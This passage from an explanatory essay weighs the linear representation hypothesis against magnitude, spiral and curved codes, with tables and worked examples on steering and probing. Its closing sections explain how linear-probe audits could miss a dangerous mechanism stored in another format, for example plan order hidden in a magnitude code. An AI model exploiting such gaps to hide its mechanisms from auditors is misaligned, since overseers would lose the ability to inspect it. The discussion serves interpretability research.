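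Reading a token from a given place is another matter. For a linear readout, Garg and colleagues require each feature to have a probe vector whose inner product with the activation is close to the feature's value. The feature vectors themselves don't have to be orthogonal. Each probe only has to be nearly orthogonal to the vectors of the *other* features, so suitable probes can separate even two strongly correlated features. But they can't separate parallel ones. If a probe w detects a in second place, then

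⟨w, 0.4 e(a)⟩ = 1, so ⟨w, e(a)⟩ = 2.5

and the probe responds two and a half times as strongly to a in first place. More dimensions would not help as long as the two vectors stay parallel.

The same calculation shows that the code violates Olah's second condition. Making the vector for "a in second place" 2.5 times as long gives the vector for "a in first place", which represents a different fact rather than the same fact more strongly.

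Csordás and colleagues conclude that the code does not fit the hypothesis, because any direction cuts across several layers of the onion. They focus on the claim about directions, which Olah considered the more important one. They cite his warning about non-linear representations to explain why a counterexample matters.

A defender of the hypothesis could answer that they chose the wrong features. Let the feature be the token a wherever it occurs, with its scales added together as its intensity. The memory for (b, a, a) is then

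1 · e(b) + 0.56 · e(a)

With these features, both of Olah's conditions hold, and a linear probe can read each intensity. The toy model's decoder also works this way, since it only finds the largest intensity and never reads the second place directly. On this view, the order of the tokens is information contained in the intensities, as digits are contained in a number.

This is a good description of the decoder, but it keeps the hypothesis true by making it less informative. An intensity of 0.56 would usually mean that a is moderately present, but here it means that a is in the second and third places and not the first. Nobody could work this out without knowing the schedule of scales. In a comment on his essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith described using a vaguer definition of "feature" as a common way to rescue the hypothesis.

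The magnitude code is compatible with additive encoding, but it refutes the claim that networks always store the item at each place in a linearly readable form. It also refutes Olah's version of the hypothesis if the features must be the facts the task is about, namely which token is in which place.

### Why the spiral code is a weaker counterexample

In a spiral code, the vectors for one phoneme at two positions generally point in different directions, so lengthening one doesn't produce the other. The code can therefore satisfy Olah's second condition, and linear readout is possible in principle.

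Suppose a phoneme has the vector (1, 1) in first place and (−0.5, 0.5) in second. The probe (−1, 1) gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If the vector keeps turning by 90 degrees and halving in length at each position, the third vector is (−0.25, −0.25), which lies on the same line as the first, so two dimensions are not enough for three positions. The word-repeating LSTM has 128 pairs of entries, and the spiral formula lets them turn at different speeds, so the network has far more dimensions in which to separate positions.

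The failure of subspace swaps in this LSTM isn't enough to refute the linear representation hypothesis. A swap works only if each position has a separate block of coordinates, whereas the hypothesis requires only a direction for each phoneme at each position, and in superposition these directions can overlap. In the small GRUs, a linear probe also failed, which made the case against the hypothesis much stronger. A linear probe on the LSTM would show whether its code is linearly readable.

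Momeni and colleagues conclude only that a network can bind items to positions without dedicated slots. They describe the code as a compressed tensor product, which is also additive because the network sums one product of phoneme and position for each place in the word.

### The count curve is linear in most senses

Haiku's representation of the count contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which each variable has one direction. A linear probe can estimate the count from a single weighted sum, but the average activations follow a curve through six dimensions.

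The count behaves linearly in other respects. It lies in a linear subspace, adding a difference of averages changes it, and the boundary heads shift it along its curve with a linear map. Quantities also seem to combine by addition, at least near the end of the model, where the vectors for the characters remaining and the length of the next word are nearly orthogonal. The quantities aren't perfectly separated, since some count features also depend on the line width.

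Gurnee and colleagues adopt Olah's view of scaling, in which the whole curve can shrink towards the origin. Their proposal that a vector's length represents the model's confidence is untested, but it would fit the idea that scaling represents intensity.

The doubts about the weekday circle apply less here. With only seven days, the arcs between them could be empty, but tokens in real text occur at every count from 1 to 150. Ten features cover that range, roughly 15 counts per feature, so the stretches between the feature directions are also occupied.

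The next table compares the codes with four versions of the hypothesis. A feature is a particular item in a particular place for the codes that bind items to places, and the count for the curve.

| Code | One direction per feature | Features add | Length means intensity | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspaces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magnitude code | No, places share directions | Yes | No, it gives the place | No |
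| Spiral code | Possible in superposition | Approximately | Possible | Depends on the angles and the number of dimensions |
| Count curve | No | Approximately | Proposed | Good for an estimate of the count |

### Ten features or one curve

Someone who prefers one-dimensional features can still describe the count with Haiku's ten count features, each with its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues regard this description and the curve as two views of the same object.

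In terms of features, a boundary head has a table of weights that sets how strongly each count feature interacts with each line-width feature. With ten of each, the table would have 100 entries. In terms of curves, the head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other at a certain offset.

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of the feature-based description a *complexity tax*. The features may describe the model correctly, but in many small pieces that hide a simple pattern. They still consider any true and understandable description an achievement, and doubt they would have found the curve without the features.

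The curve also has drawbacks. To draw it, researchers must know the variable and label each token with its value, which is easy for a character count but much harder for a concept with no obvious scale. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call for methods that find such structures without labels.

Smith had raised a related objection to cataloguing features. He recalled a character in a Borges story who gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system. A dictionary with a separate feature for each of 150 counts would have the same fault. Even if every entry were accurate, a reader couldn't tell from the list that 43 comes after 42 or that the same rotation adds eight to any count.

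The curve isn't a decisive counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, because the activations can be described either as one curve or as ten features. The curve shows that the count, taken as one feature, doesn't have one direction. A defender can reply that the model has ten features and that "the count" is our summary of them. The main objection to this reply is that the ten-feature description is more complex.

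### How researchers have responded

Several later papers treat the strong form as refuted. Lee and colleagues list both the onion code and the circular features as counterexamples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. But the claim it rejects is very demanding, since it requires all features to have linear, universal, scalable and disentangled directions. The paper also cites the onion result as evidence from small language models, although Csordás and colleagues trained only GRUs. The evidence from circles and curves is more relevant to transformers, and it counts mainly against the claim that features are one-dimensional.

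Both Olah and Gurnee et al. treat circles and curves as part of a broader linear theory. An advantage of this view is that most existing methods still work. It could become too permissive, because any point lies on a ray from the origin, but it remains testable because it also requires features to combine by addition. The theory would fail if, for example, the vector for a count of 42 had to change completely whenever the topic of the text changed.

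Smith doubts the strong form for a more general reason. He argues that a network may have an ability without storing the knowledge behind it in any feature. A chess program can move knights correctly through many small circuits working together, even if no direction represents the rule. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He mainly meant the version in which every feature also has a single human meaning. He remains sceptical of the version without that requirement but finds it easier to defend.

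Smith's argument doesn't depend on onion-like or curved codes, and these codes give it only limited support. In each of them, the network stores the information explicitly, and researchers have found ways to edit it. The codes show that the format can be more complicated than a list of directions, but they don't address whether some knowledge has no explicit format at all.

### Steering and editing

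*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Users normally choose the vector's direction to control what changes and its strength to control how much. In a magnitude code, the strength also determines what changes.

Take the list (a, a, b) in the toy memory, which gives (1.4, 0.16), and add e(b) − e(a) at increasing strength:

| Strength | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
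|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | (1.4, 0.16) | (1.2, 0.36) | (1.0, 0.56) | (0.6, 0.96) | (0.4, 1.16) |
| Output | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab |

The output steps through the lists in order, like a binary counter, rather than gradually gaining more b's. Only a strength of 0.4 changes the second token alone. A user who tried 0.2 and then 0.8 might conclude that the vector's effects are erratic, although the code is regular.

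On a curve, the vector that adds a given amount to a count depends on the starting count. If the counts lie on a circle with a period of 150, subtracting the vector for 42 from the vector for 50 gives a vector that moves 42 to 50. The same vector moves 45 to almost exactly 53, but it moves 117, on the opposite side of the circle, back to about 110. A rotation would add eight from any starting count. This could be one reason why, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes, linear directions often work over a useful range without being the whole code.

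Removing information can go wrong in similar ways. Deleting the axis for *a* from the toy memory removes every *a* in the list, and no axis represents only the second place. To remove a count stored along a curve, one has to delete all the dimensions the curve bends through, or later layers may recover the count from the dimensions that remain.

### Auditing a model

Auditors often train a linear probe to check whether a model has some piece of information. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in another format, as it was in the smallest GRUs.

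Smith points out that some proposals for AI safety rely on checking whether each of a model's features is safe, which is a doubtful strategy if the strong form of the hypothesis is false. Suppose a model stored the steps of a plan in a magnitude code. "Back up the files, then delete them" would activate the same features as "delete the files, then back them up", so an auditor who checked only which features were active would approve both plans.

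Csordás and colleagues say their result matters because interpretability methods that can find only codes that fit the linear representation hypothesis could miss a dangerous mechanism in another format. Much interpretability research aims to certify models as safe and to detect such mechanisms before they do harm. The researchers therefore argue for studying models without assuming the hypothesis in advance.

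How much this matters today depends on the code. Haiku's count curve showed up in a crosscoder, so the linear assumption mainly created extra work there. With a magnitude code, the same tool could misrepresent the order of items, but so far the clear examples come from small recurrent networks.
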